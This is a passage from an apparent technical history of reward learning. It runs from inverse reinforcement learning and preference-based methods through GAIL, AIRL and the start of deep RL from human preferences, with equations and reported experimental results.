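In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. In one experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which had a positive reward. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more, and those that used a single rule for each region never reached that level because such rules were not flexible enough.

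The driving experiment used five driving styles, with one demonstration of each. For each demonstration, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes on a motorway where every other car was slower. The 15 features recorded the car's lane, or the side on which it had left the road, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. For these two styles, the table gives some of the feature expectations, which are roughly shares of the time, and the weights that produced the learned policies.

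| | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, demonstrated | 0% | 13% | 20% | 60% |
| Nice, learned | 0.01% | 9% | 23% | 60% |
| Nice, weight | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty, demonstrated | 12% | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Nasty, learned | 13% | 10% | 32% | 58% |
| Nasty, weight | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |

The learned policies imitated all five styles recognisably, though the match was looser for the nasty driver, who spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learned policy. The weights mostly make sense too, although the theory gives no reason to expect that. They penalise collisions for the nice driver and strongly reward them for the nasty one. The experiment was more a demonstration than a test, because Abbeel and Ng chose the final policy for each style by looking at the candidates from 30 rounds of the loop.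 With no true reward to check against, they could only report that the driving looked right.

### A distribution over rewards

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) presents a method that assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates it with each action the expert takes. The method does not pick a single reward, because many can fit the same behaviour. In the paper's example, an action leads by chance to one of three states, and the expert keeps returning to take that action. The expert may want any one of the three states.

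For this they needed a model of an expert who makes mistakes. Let $Q^*(s, a; R)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally under reward $R$. The expert chooses $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q^*(s, a; R))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha\, Q^*(s, a'; R))}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a more reliable expert. This is again Luce's rule, applied to one action at a time. Bayes' theorem then combines it with a prior, a distribution that describes what the observer believed about rewards beforehand:

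$$P(R \mid \text{observations}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

A reward of zero for both rooms fits the cat's behavior much worse here than it did with Ng and Russell. It makes each choice a coin toss, so the probability of ten visits to the kitchen in a row is 1 in 1,024. Under a reward that makes the kitchen 90% likely each time, the probability is 35%, about 357 times as high. Because the model assumes that the cat sometimes errs, the cat's consistency is evidence that the kitchen has a higher reward. Rewards of 5 and 5 still can't be distinguished from 0 and 0, and the general study of such ambiguities came later. If the cat never chooses the hall, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two rewards grows, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

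The prior can include knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero for tasks where most states don't matter, and one with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few goals. They also tested priors on computer-generated adventure games in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon. Nearby situations in these games tend to be worth similar amounts (whether a door is locked makes no difference once the agent has the treasure), and a prior that included this gave significantly more accurate rewards than one that didn't.

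They proved that when the observer knows the expert's full policy and the policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. The penalty in the linear programme is therefore equivalent to a prior belief that most states have rewards near zero.

An agent can use the whole distribution over reward functions by averaging them and finding the best policy for the average. This policy maximises expected return because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the state rewards, so its average value across the reward functions equals its value under the average reward. However, averaging treats a state equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 the same as one known to be worth 0.

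Computing the average is harder. Ramachandran and Amir take a random walk through possible reward functions, changing one slightly at each step and accepting or rejecting the change according to how probable the result is. Each step needs the optimal policy for the new reward, so they start from the previous policy, which usually needs only small corrections. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and with two kinds of deliberately imperfect expert, both the rewards and the resulting policies were closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. That algorithm assumes a perfect expert, so the comparison rather favoured the newer method.

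### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Feature matching had an ambiguity of its own, because many different policies and mixtures can produce the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved it with a principle from statistics. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average features, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the least preference of its own. Where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

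$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(w \cdot f(\tau'))$$

where $f(\tau)$ adds up the features along trajectory $\tau$. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by $e$. The normalising sum $Z(w)$ runs over every trajectory the expert could have taken, and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

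Suppose there are only two routes to work, and a driver takes route A on 80% of days and route B on the rest. Then

$$0.8 = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The Bradley–Terry model would give the same gap if 80% of people asked to compare the two routes had preferred A, because when there are only two options, demonstrating one is equivalent to choosing it over the other.

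The fitting procedure maximises the probability of the demonstrated routes. The logarithm of that probability, averaged over demonstrations, has the gradient

$$\nabla L(w) = \bar f - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\, f(\tau)$$

where $\bar f$ is the expert's average features. The gradient is the difference between what the expert did and what the model expects. Say the only feature is the number of left turns, with one on route A and three on route B. The driver averages $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$ left turns. With a weight of zero the model expects 2, so the gradient is −0.6 and the weight falls. It stops at −0.69, where the model also expects 1.4. At that point the learned policy's features match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here as well.

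Suppose the driver could also have taken a third route, C, with two left turns, but never did. The driver's average is still 1.4 left turns, but the model must now spread its probability over three routes, so the fitted weight becomes −1.06. The reward gap between A and B grows from 1.39 to 2.12, even though the driver's behavior is the same. The model also predicts that the driver takes C on 24% of days, because a single feature can't capture why the driver avoids it. An analyst who overlooked C would therefore learn a different reward from the same driving. A comparison between two options avoids this problem because its normalizing sum has only two terms, both known.

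Road networks have too many routes to list. With three ways on at each of 30 junctions, there are about 200 trillion sequences of turns. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination, calculating a total for each junction. For each road leaving the junction, they multiply $e$ to the power of the road's reward by the total at the road's far end, then add up the results. A road's share of the junction's total is the probability of taking it. A second pass, forwards from the starting point, gives the expected number of visits to each road, which is all that the gradient requires. The passes take time in proportion to the number of roads and the number of steps, so they are quick enough to repeat at every update of the weights. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 method is only an approximation. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement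 Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a later variant, maximum causal entropy, as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

Ziebart and colleagues preferred assigning probabilities to whole routes over the action-by-action model that Ramachandran and Amir used. They give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first turn, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Its probabilities change on the way back, where the routes divide at different places, which is strange for a model of preferences. But the maximum-entropy model's equal split isn't always right either. If the two routes that share a turn differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most drivers would probably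 see two options, not three. Economists had found the same weakness in Luce's rule.

The researchers tested the models on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS receivers recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 road segments, which served as the states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. The researchers discarded about 30% of some 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. The 22 features of each route were the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end.

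| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum-margin planning, a method from 2006, looks for a reward under which the expert's route scores higher than all others by a clear margin. It struggles when no such reward exists, as with a driver who varies his route for no visible reason. The gains from maximum entropy were statistically significant on every measure, but they were small in the first two columns. Road speeds alone were enough to predict 72% of the distance, learning a reward of any kind added three to six percentage points, and maximum entropy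 accounted for about one of those. Its advantage is clearer in the last column, where it gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability on average, if the figures are natural logarithms. That matters for predicting how likely a driver is to use a particular street, which the first two models in the table cannot do.

In this experiment, Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict what drivers would do and to recommend routes, and they did not use the learned reward to train a policy. They also used the model to guess a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. The reward transferred, as a reward should. They fitted a single set of weights to trips with many destinations, and the same weights apply to a town the drivers have never visited, if someone has recorded its speed limits and lanes.

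### What the methods needed

All of these methods need someone who can perform the task. *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of course slides by Parr (2024), gives riding a bicycle as a task where people would struggle to say what they are optimising. The task suits inverse reinforcement learning because many people can ride a bicycle. But a person cannot show a six-legged robot how to walk by walking. The expert must also perform the task well, or at least make the kinds of mistakes the model assumes. If a taxi driver always took a scenic detour to overcharge tourists, he would appear to value the scenery.

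The methods also require a way to predict what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Ng and Russell's condition contains the transition table for every action, including those the agent never takes. Abbeel and Ng could use a simulator instead, and Ziebart and colleagues had a road map. For a robot handling cloth, or any task that involves other people, a usable model of the dynamics may be harder to get than a reward function.

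In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun note that most earlier algorithms used a weighted sum of given features. They replace the sum with a more flexible function of the features. Abbeel and Ng had listed non-linear rewards and the automatic construction of features as open problems, and researchers later used neural networks to address both. Ziebart and colleagues' model had no feature for the time of day, so it could not represent a driver who avoids a road only in the rush hour. They planned to add the time of day and the weather, and to infer further features for particular regions or single roads.

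Most of the computation went into planning. Evaluating a candidate reward requires working out how an agent would behave under it, which means solving a reinforcement learning problem or something close to one. Abbeel and Ng solved one in each of the 30 rounds for each driving style. Ramachandran and Amir had to keep an optimal policy up to date throughout their random walk, and Ziebart and colleagues had to run their two passes for each update of the weights. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) list the growth of this computation with problem size among the main difficulties. They also describe extensions for observers who see only part of the behaviour or have an incomplete model of the environment.

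Lima (2006) describes a variant called "IRL with Evaluation" that uses no demonstrations. An evaluator who never performs the task judges how good different behaviours are relative to one another, and the method infers the reward from those judgements.

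## Learning from ratings and comparisons before deep networks, 2008 to 2016

From 2008, several research groups trained agents with feedback from people who watched and judged the agents but did not have to perform the task. Some rated single actions, and others compared whole attempts.

### Rating an agent as it acts

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watches an agent on a screen and gives it signals of approval or disapproval. The agent learns a function $\hat H(s, a)$ that predicts the person's rating of action $a$ in state $s$, and then takes whichever action has the highest predicted rating. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the person presses one of two keys, and the prediction is a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot f(s,a)$. After a rating $h$, the weights change by

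$$\Delta w = \alpha\,\big(h - w \cdot f(s,a)\big)\, f(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. When nobody presses a key, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have looked away or gone home satisfied.

Knox and Stone thought it was a mistake to treat a trainer's ratings as an ordinary reward, as earlier researchers had done, sometimes adding them to the task's own reward. A trainer who sees a Tetris piece cover a hole disapproves at once, although the damage comes many pieces later. Because the rating already takes the future into account, it is closer to a prediction of return than to a reward, and an agent that added up future ratings would count the same consequences repeatedly.

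Suppose a trainer wants a simulated dog to go to its basket, and approves each step towards it but ignores steps away. An agent that maximises total approval would do best to walk back and forth forever. A TAMER agent chooses the action with the highest predicted rating now, without counting later approval, so it keeps walking towards the basket.

The drawback is that the agent depends on the trainer's foresight. Knox and Stone also suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same behaviour earns less approval later. They wrote that the learned function would ideally at least rank actions in the same order as the trainer does. Sun and colleagues later proposed this property, order consistency, for reward models.

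In fast tasks, a trainer's key press comes too late to match to a single action. Knox and Stone therefore divided each rating among recent actions, according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each. In one task the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

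Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game of the third run. The nearest comparable algorithm without a trainer took 120 games to reach 50 lines. Algorithms that searched directly for good policies did far better in the end. The best cleared 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned almost nothing in the first 500. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better.

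The fast task was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents for it. Over 20 attempts, their agents did better in total than two versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, though the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than one of those versions. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

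### Ranking whole attempts

TAMER requires someone who can tell whether an action is good. This is difficult with the swarms of small robots that interested Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, because a person may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what any one robot should do next. The person can't demonstrate the behaviour either, and simulating a large swarm is slow and inaccurate. But the person can watch two attempts and say which was better.

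In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described a loop in which a robot learns from an expert's rankings. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against the earlier ones. An algorithm fits a score to the ranking, and the robot tries out new policies on its own, using the score to choose which one to demonstrate next.

The score is linear, $w \cdot \mu$, but no one had to choose the features by hand. A clustering algorithm grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings, adding a new cluster whenever a reading was unlike all the earlier ones. The list $\mu$ gives the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. The weights come from

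$$\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_{i \succ j} \max\big(0,\; 1 - w \cdot (\mu_i - \mu_j)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in which the expert ranked attempt $i$ above attempt $j$, and $C$ sets how much violations of the ranking matter. A pair stops contributing once its scores differ by 1 in the right direction. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, never quite reaches zero, and it comes from a model of how often people choose each option, which this loss lacks.

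A cluster the robot has never visited has a weight of zero, so the score alone does not reward exploration. Akrour and colleagues added a bonus for behaving differently from earlier demonstrations.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot whose infrared sensors reached only 6 cm had to find the far end of a maze. The method needed an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for a version that used the expert's rankings directly, without learning a score. Each demonstration was ranked against all earlier ones, so 39 demonstrations give 741 ordered pairs. In the second task, where two robots had to explore together, learning a score made the search about ten times as fast. The expert in both tasks was a rule that computed the preferences, so neither test shows how human error would affect the method.

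The robot's controller was a small neural network with 121 parameters. When Akrour and colleagues fitted the score to those parameters instead of the clusters, the score gave no advantage over using the rankings directly. The expert's preferences are about behaviour, and controllers with similar parameters don't necessarily behave alike. A tiny change to one parameter can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle.

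### Learning a policy, a preference model or a utility

In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) group methods by what they learn from comparisons. Some learn a policy directly, some learn a model of which option the expert prefers, and others learn a utility, the survey's term for a numerical score.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), learn a policy. The expert sees two short runs from the same state and picks one. Wilson and colleagues assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the run that looks more like it. As Wirth and colleagues describe the model, it amounts to

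$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \pi) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_\pi(\tau_2) - d_\pi(\tau_1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $d_\pi(\tau)$ is the average distance between run $\tau$ and what policy $\pi$ would have done, $\sigma$ is the expert's noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's Case V, with closeness to the target in place of a score. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each policy, much as Ramachandran and Amir's method gives one for each reward. The weak point is the distance. Passing a tree on the left may be as good as passing it on the right, but the two paths are far apart.

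*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that learns a preference model, partly because designers often choose numerical rewards arbitrarily. Wirth and colleagues give the example of planning cancer treatment, where a patient's death should have an infinitely negative reward, but standard algorithms can't handle infinity, so the designer has to make up a finite number. Fürnkranz and colleagues avoid this by ranking actions. In each of a sample of states, the agent tries every available action, following its current policy to the end after each one. The outcomes show which actions are better, and these comparisons train a classifier for each pair of actions, so four actions need six classifiers. In a new state, each classifier votes for one action, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. The comparisons depend on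 the policy followed after each action, so the agent has to collect new ones whenever the policy improves.

Akrour's methods learn a utility that can score new behaviour without further input from the expert. By 2014, his group had a version that scored each step and summed the scores, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms could maximise a reward learned from comparisons of whole trajectories. It also allowed for mistakes by the expert, modelled as more likely when two trajectories were close in quality. Wirth and colleagues favour such step-by-step rewards because they transfer more easily to new settings. But this only works if the expert's judgement of a trajectory is a sum over its steps. For example, a reward based only on a robot's current position cannot capture an expert's objection to the robot crossing the kitchen twice.

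### Choosing the next question

Asking about randomly chosen pairs of trajectories wastes the expert's time. Suppose a car's reward is a weighted sum of two features, its speed and its distance from other cars. Doubling both weights would not change which of two trajectories scores higher, so the only unknown is the direction of the pair of weights, which can be any angle in a full circle. Each comparison corresponds to a line through the centre of the circle, and the answer shows which side of the line the weights are on. If the expert never errs, the first answer leaves a range of 180°. A second question whose line goes through the middle of that range leaves 90°, and after five well-chosen questions only 11.25° remains. At that point, a line drawn at random has a one in 16 chance of passing through the remaining range, and if it misses, the answer can be predicted from the earlier ones.

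In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues applied this idea to driving. They chose comparisons because people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or to say how much reward it should get. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights and generates two trajectories for a person to compare, chosen so that the answer will rule out as much as possible of the remaining volume of weights. In simulated driving, this approached the true reward faster than asking questions without such a criterion or choosing them without generating new trajectories. They also proved a bound on the number of questions needed and tried the method with people. Researchers have since used similar criteria with features taken from language models.

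People make mistakes, so an even split is not enough to make a question useful. If the two trajectories are nearly identical, the person may guess.

Shrinking the uncertainty is also not quite the same as finding good behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, care mainly about the second. Their algorithm compares each new attempt $\tau$ with the best one so far, $\tau^*$, and chooses $\tau$ to maximise an approximation to

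$$P(\tau \succ \tau^*)\,\mathbb{E}[U(\tau) \mid \tau \succ \tau^*] + P(\tau^* \succ \tau)\,\mathbb{E}[U(\tau^*) \mid \tau^* \succ \tau]$$

where $U$ is the unknown utility. This is the expected quality of whichever attempt the expert ends up preferring.

For example, suppose the best attempt so far is worth 5. Attempt A is equally likely to be worth 6 or 4, while attempt B has a 25% chance of being worth 9 and is otherwise worth 0. Asking about A reduces uncertainty more because its two outcomes are equally likely, but the formula gives 5.5 for A and 6 for B. B's average value is only 2.25, well below the current best, but B is still worth showing to the expert because the robot can keep the old policy if she says B is bad.

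Wilson and colleagues tried two other criteria for choosing questions. One selects pairs of policies that behave very differently, and the other selects the question whose answer is expected to change the probabilities most. On four benchmark problems, they found that using these criteria could be much more efficient than asking at random.

Working out the best question to ask takes time, and the person answering has to wait. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) shortens the wait by choosing several questions at once, while still keeping the number of questions low.

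### Small tasks and scarce answers

The amount of feedback varied enormously between tasks. The last three rows of the table come from Wirth and colleagues' survey.

| Task | What the score depended on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Maze (Akrour and colleagues) | Under 1,000 clusters of sensor and motor readings | 39 ranked demonstrations |
| Mountain Car and simulated cancer treatment (Akrour and colleagues) | Clusters of the same kind | About two dozen rankings |
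| Standard toy problems | Varied by method | Typically 5 to 40 comparisons |
| Planning a robot arm's movements | Chosen features of a trajectory | 20 rounds of picking the best of five |
| Chess | 15 chosen features | 2.12 million comparisons |

The low numbers in the third row are for easy problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and a program that knew the true return usually made the comparisons. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a later set of slides, notes that most research in the field has used simulated users.

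The chess result shows that learning a function with few features can still require many comparisons. The comparisons came from published games in which experts had marked good moves, blunders and winning positions, so collecting them took the researchers almost no effort. Even with 2.12 million comparisons, the learned function only approached the performance of a handcrafted one.

Most methods relied on features chosen by hand for the task. Akrour's clusters avoided this, but their number grows exponentially as they get finer. A few researchers used kernels, which let a score depend non-linearly on features, but Wirth and colleagues found that these took too much computation in large problems. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in learning from demonstrations in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, between rewards that are linear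 in predefined features and flexible ones that need a very large amount of data.

Comparisons make this trade-off worse because an answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient for this reason, and combine comparisons with demonstrations.

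The trajectories also had to start in the same state. Otherwise, the expert might prefer one because it had an easier start, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could tell whether the start or the actions explained the preference. Comparisons of two responses to one prompt meet this requirement because the prompt is the shared starting state.

Wirth and colleagues' survey came out in December 2017, late enough to include a new method that used a deep neural network as the reward function. The method could handle video games and simulated walking robots but needed several hundred comparisons.

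## Neural networks as reward functions, 2015 to 2019

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers replaced hand-chosen features with neural networks that learned their own features. They began with methods that learn from demonstrations and turned to comparisons in 2017.

### A network inside the maximum entropy model

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the model that Ziebart and colleagues had applied to taxi drivers, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. They changed only the form of the reward, from a weighted sum of features to a network with parameters $\theta$. The gradient for fitting it to demonstrations is

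$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)\,\nabla r(s;\theta)$$

where $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the expert visits state $s$, and $\mu_\theta(s)$ is how often the model expects a visit under the current reward. Each update pushes the reward up in states that the expert visits more than the model expects, and down in states that the expert visits less. If $r$ is a weighted sum, $\nabla r(s;\theta)$ is the list of features, and the formula becomes the difference in average features from the taxi study.

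In one test of a neural network as a reward function, every cell of a grid is randomly blue or red. The reward of a cell is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The inputs to the reward function are the colours of those nine cells. A weighted sum that treats the nine cells alike must rise or fall steadily with the number of blue ones, so it can't represent this reward. A Gaussian process, the flexible alternative from 2011, assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards, but a block with four blue cells can differ from one with five in a single cell. It therefore needed many demonstrations to cover the 512 possible blocks, whereas the network reconstructed the rewards accurately from 128. On an older benchmark, where the reward depended on distances to coloured objects, the Gaussian process needed fewer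 demonstrations than the network.

Wulfmeier and colleagues then tested the network without the prepared features. Its only input was a map of which object was in each cell, so it had to learn which distances and neighbours mattered. With enough demonstrations, it performed almost as well as it had with the ideal features.

These were toy problems on grids of about a thousand cells. The program also had to solve a planning problem at every update, using a complete table of what each action does.

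### Estimating the normalising sum

Nobody has such a table for a robot arm pouring almonds into a cup. The arm's possible movements are also continuous, so no program can add up $\exp(R(\tau))$ over all of them to get the normalising sum $Z$, where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it from $M$ sampled trajectories:

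$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability with which the sampler produces trajectory $\tau_j$. (They write costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.)

The estimate of $Z$ depends heavily on the sampler. Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, and $\exp(R)$ is 1,000 for one of them and 1 for each of the others, so $Z$ is 1,999. Ten trajectories drawn at random will miss the high-reward one 99% of the time, and the estimate will then be 1,000. If they include it, the estimate will be 100,900. A sampler that picks trajectories in proportion to $\exp(R)$ chooses the high-reward one about half the time, and every sample gives an estimate of exactly 1,999.

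That ideal sampler is the maximum entropy policy for the current reward, which the robot is already trying to learn. Finn and colleagues therefore used the policy being trained as the sampler. The robot tries a few movements, the program uses them to update the reward, the policy improves a little, and the cycle repeats. Earlier methods trained a policy to completion for each reward update, whereas this method updates the reward during a single run of policy training.

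Infinitely many reward functions can explain an expert's behaviour, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, and neural networks make this problem worse because they can represent far more of these functions than a weighted sum can. Finn and colleagues added two penalties to narrow the choice. One discourages rewards that change abruptly along a trajectory. The other discourages rewards that drop as a demonstration goes on, which suits tasks with a goal at the end, such as putting a plate in a rack.

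Researchers tested the method on a real robot after people guided its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. A hand-written reward for the plate task made the robot so rough that it cracked a plate. With the learned reward, the robot placed the plate correctly every time, while an earlier method that sampled from a fixed distribution never succeeded.

Pouring almonds was harder, because the robot had to find the cup with a camera. When it kept learning the reward while practising at new cup positions, it succeeded in 84.7% of attempts there. When it reused the finished reward and learned only a new policy, it succeeded in 34%. With a simpler reward that didn't use a network, it failed completely. Finn and colleagues concluded that, for complex movements, the learned rewards explained the demonstrations only locally, and pointed out that one could keep the policy and discard the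 reward.

### Learning to imitate, with or without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned the need to learn a reward first when the goal is a policy. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, produces a policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. If the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of features, the policy matches only the expert's average features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, trains the policy directly to match how often the expert takes each action in each state.

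Exact matching would be useless with a few recordings, because the learner would have to avoid every situation that the expert happened not to meet. GAIL therefore trains a classifier $D$ to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner trains to produce pairs that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. If $D$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, the best possible classifier is

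$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ measure how often the expert and the learner produce that pair.

On a simulated three-dimensional humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every number of demonstrations tested, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a four-legged "ant", two methods with linear rewards did worse than random actions. The experts in these tests were programs that had learned from the true reward. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but about as much practice as the experts had needed. Behaviour cloning did better than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target.

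The classifier serves as a reward function during training. Once the learner matches the expert, $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are equal and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, so it would rate every action the same if reused in a new environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) make this point about GAIL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and propose AIRL, a method meant to produce a usable reward.

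Their first step is to build the policy's own probabilities into the classifier:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

At the end of training $D$ is still 0.5, but now this means that $f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. So $f$ contains information, but the wrong kind, because it scores each action by how likely the expert is to take it in that state. If the expert always went left around a wall, $f$ gives going left a higher score even after someone has moved the wall and blocked the way.

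The underlying trouble is a result from 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a long trajectory, the added terms cancel and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can affect. The terms therefore don't change the best policy, and demonstrations of that policy can't reveal whether they are present. They are harmless as long as $s'$ is the state the agent actually reaches. But a reward learned as a function of $s$ and $a$ has each action's old destination built into it. When the environment changes, it still rewards moves that no longer lead to good states.

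AIRL gives these terms a place of their own. It splits $f$ into

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

and keeps only $g$ after training. Because $g$ depends on the state alone, it cannot reward an action for its own sake. Fu and colleagues prove that if actions have certain outcomes and the true reward also depends only on the state, $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant and $h$ equals the value function.

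"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports tests in which a reward was learned in one environment and used to train a new policy in another. In a maze with a shifted wall, only AIRL with the state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In another test, two of a simulated ant's front legs were shrunk and disabled after the reward had been learned. Training on that reward still taught the ant to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, less than half the 316 achieved by training directly on the true reward. The policy from GAIL, transferred unchanged, scored −59.

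The state-only reward transfers to changed environments, but on at least one task it was worse for imitation when the environment stayed the same. On a simulated running "cheetah", AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with the state-only one.

### Asking people about short clips

All four methods need demonstrations, which people can't give for a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. People could rate the robot's behaviour instead, but deep reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one will sit through that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people about less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and trained a network to predict the rest of their judgements. Three processes run at the same time:

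1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. A program selects pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward network to the comparisons collected so far.

The three processes run asynchronously. The first sends new clips to the second, the second sends answers to the third, and the third sends updated reward parameters back to the first.

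Each clip lasts between one and two seconds. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards the pair in the last case. For clips A and B, the model of the person's choice is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)}, \qquad R(A) = \sum_t r(o_t, a_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ of the clip and $a_t$ is what it does. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a sum of step rewards as each clip's score. The loss is the one RankNet used, with a target of 1 for the preferred clip and ½ for a tie. The person judges a clip, while the network scores single steps.

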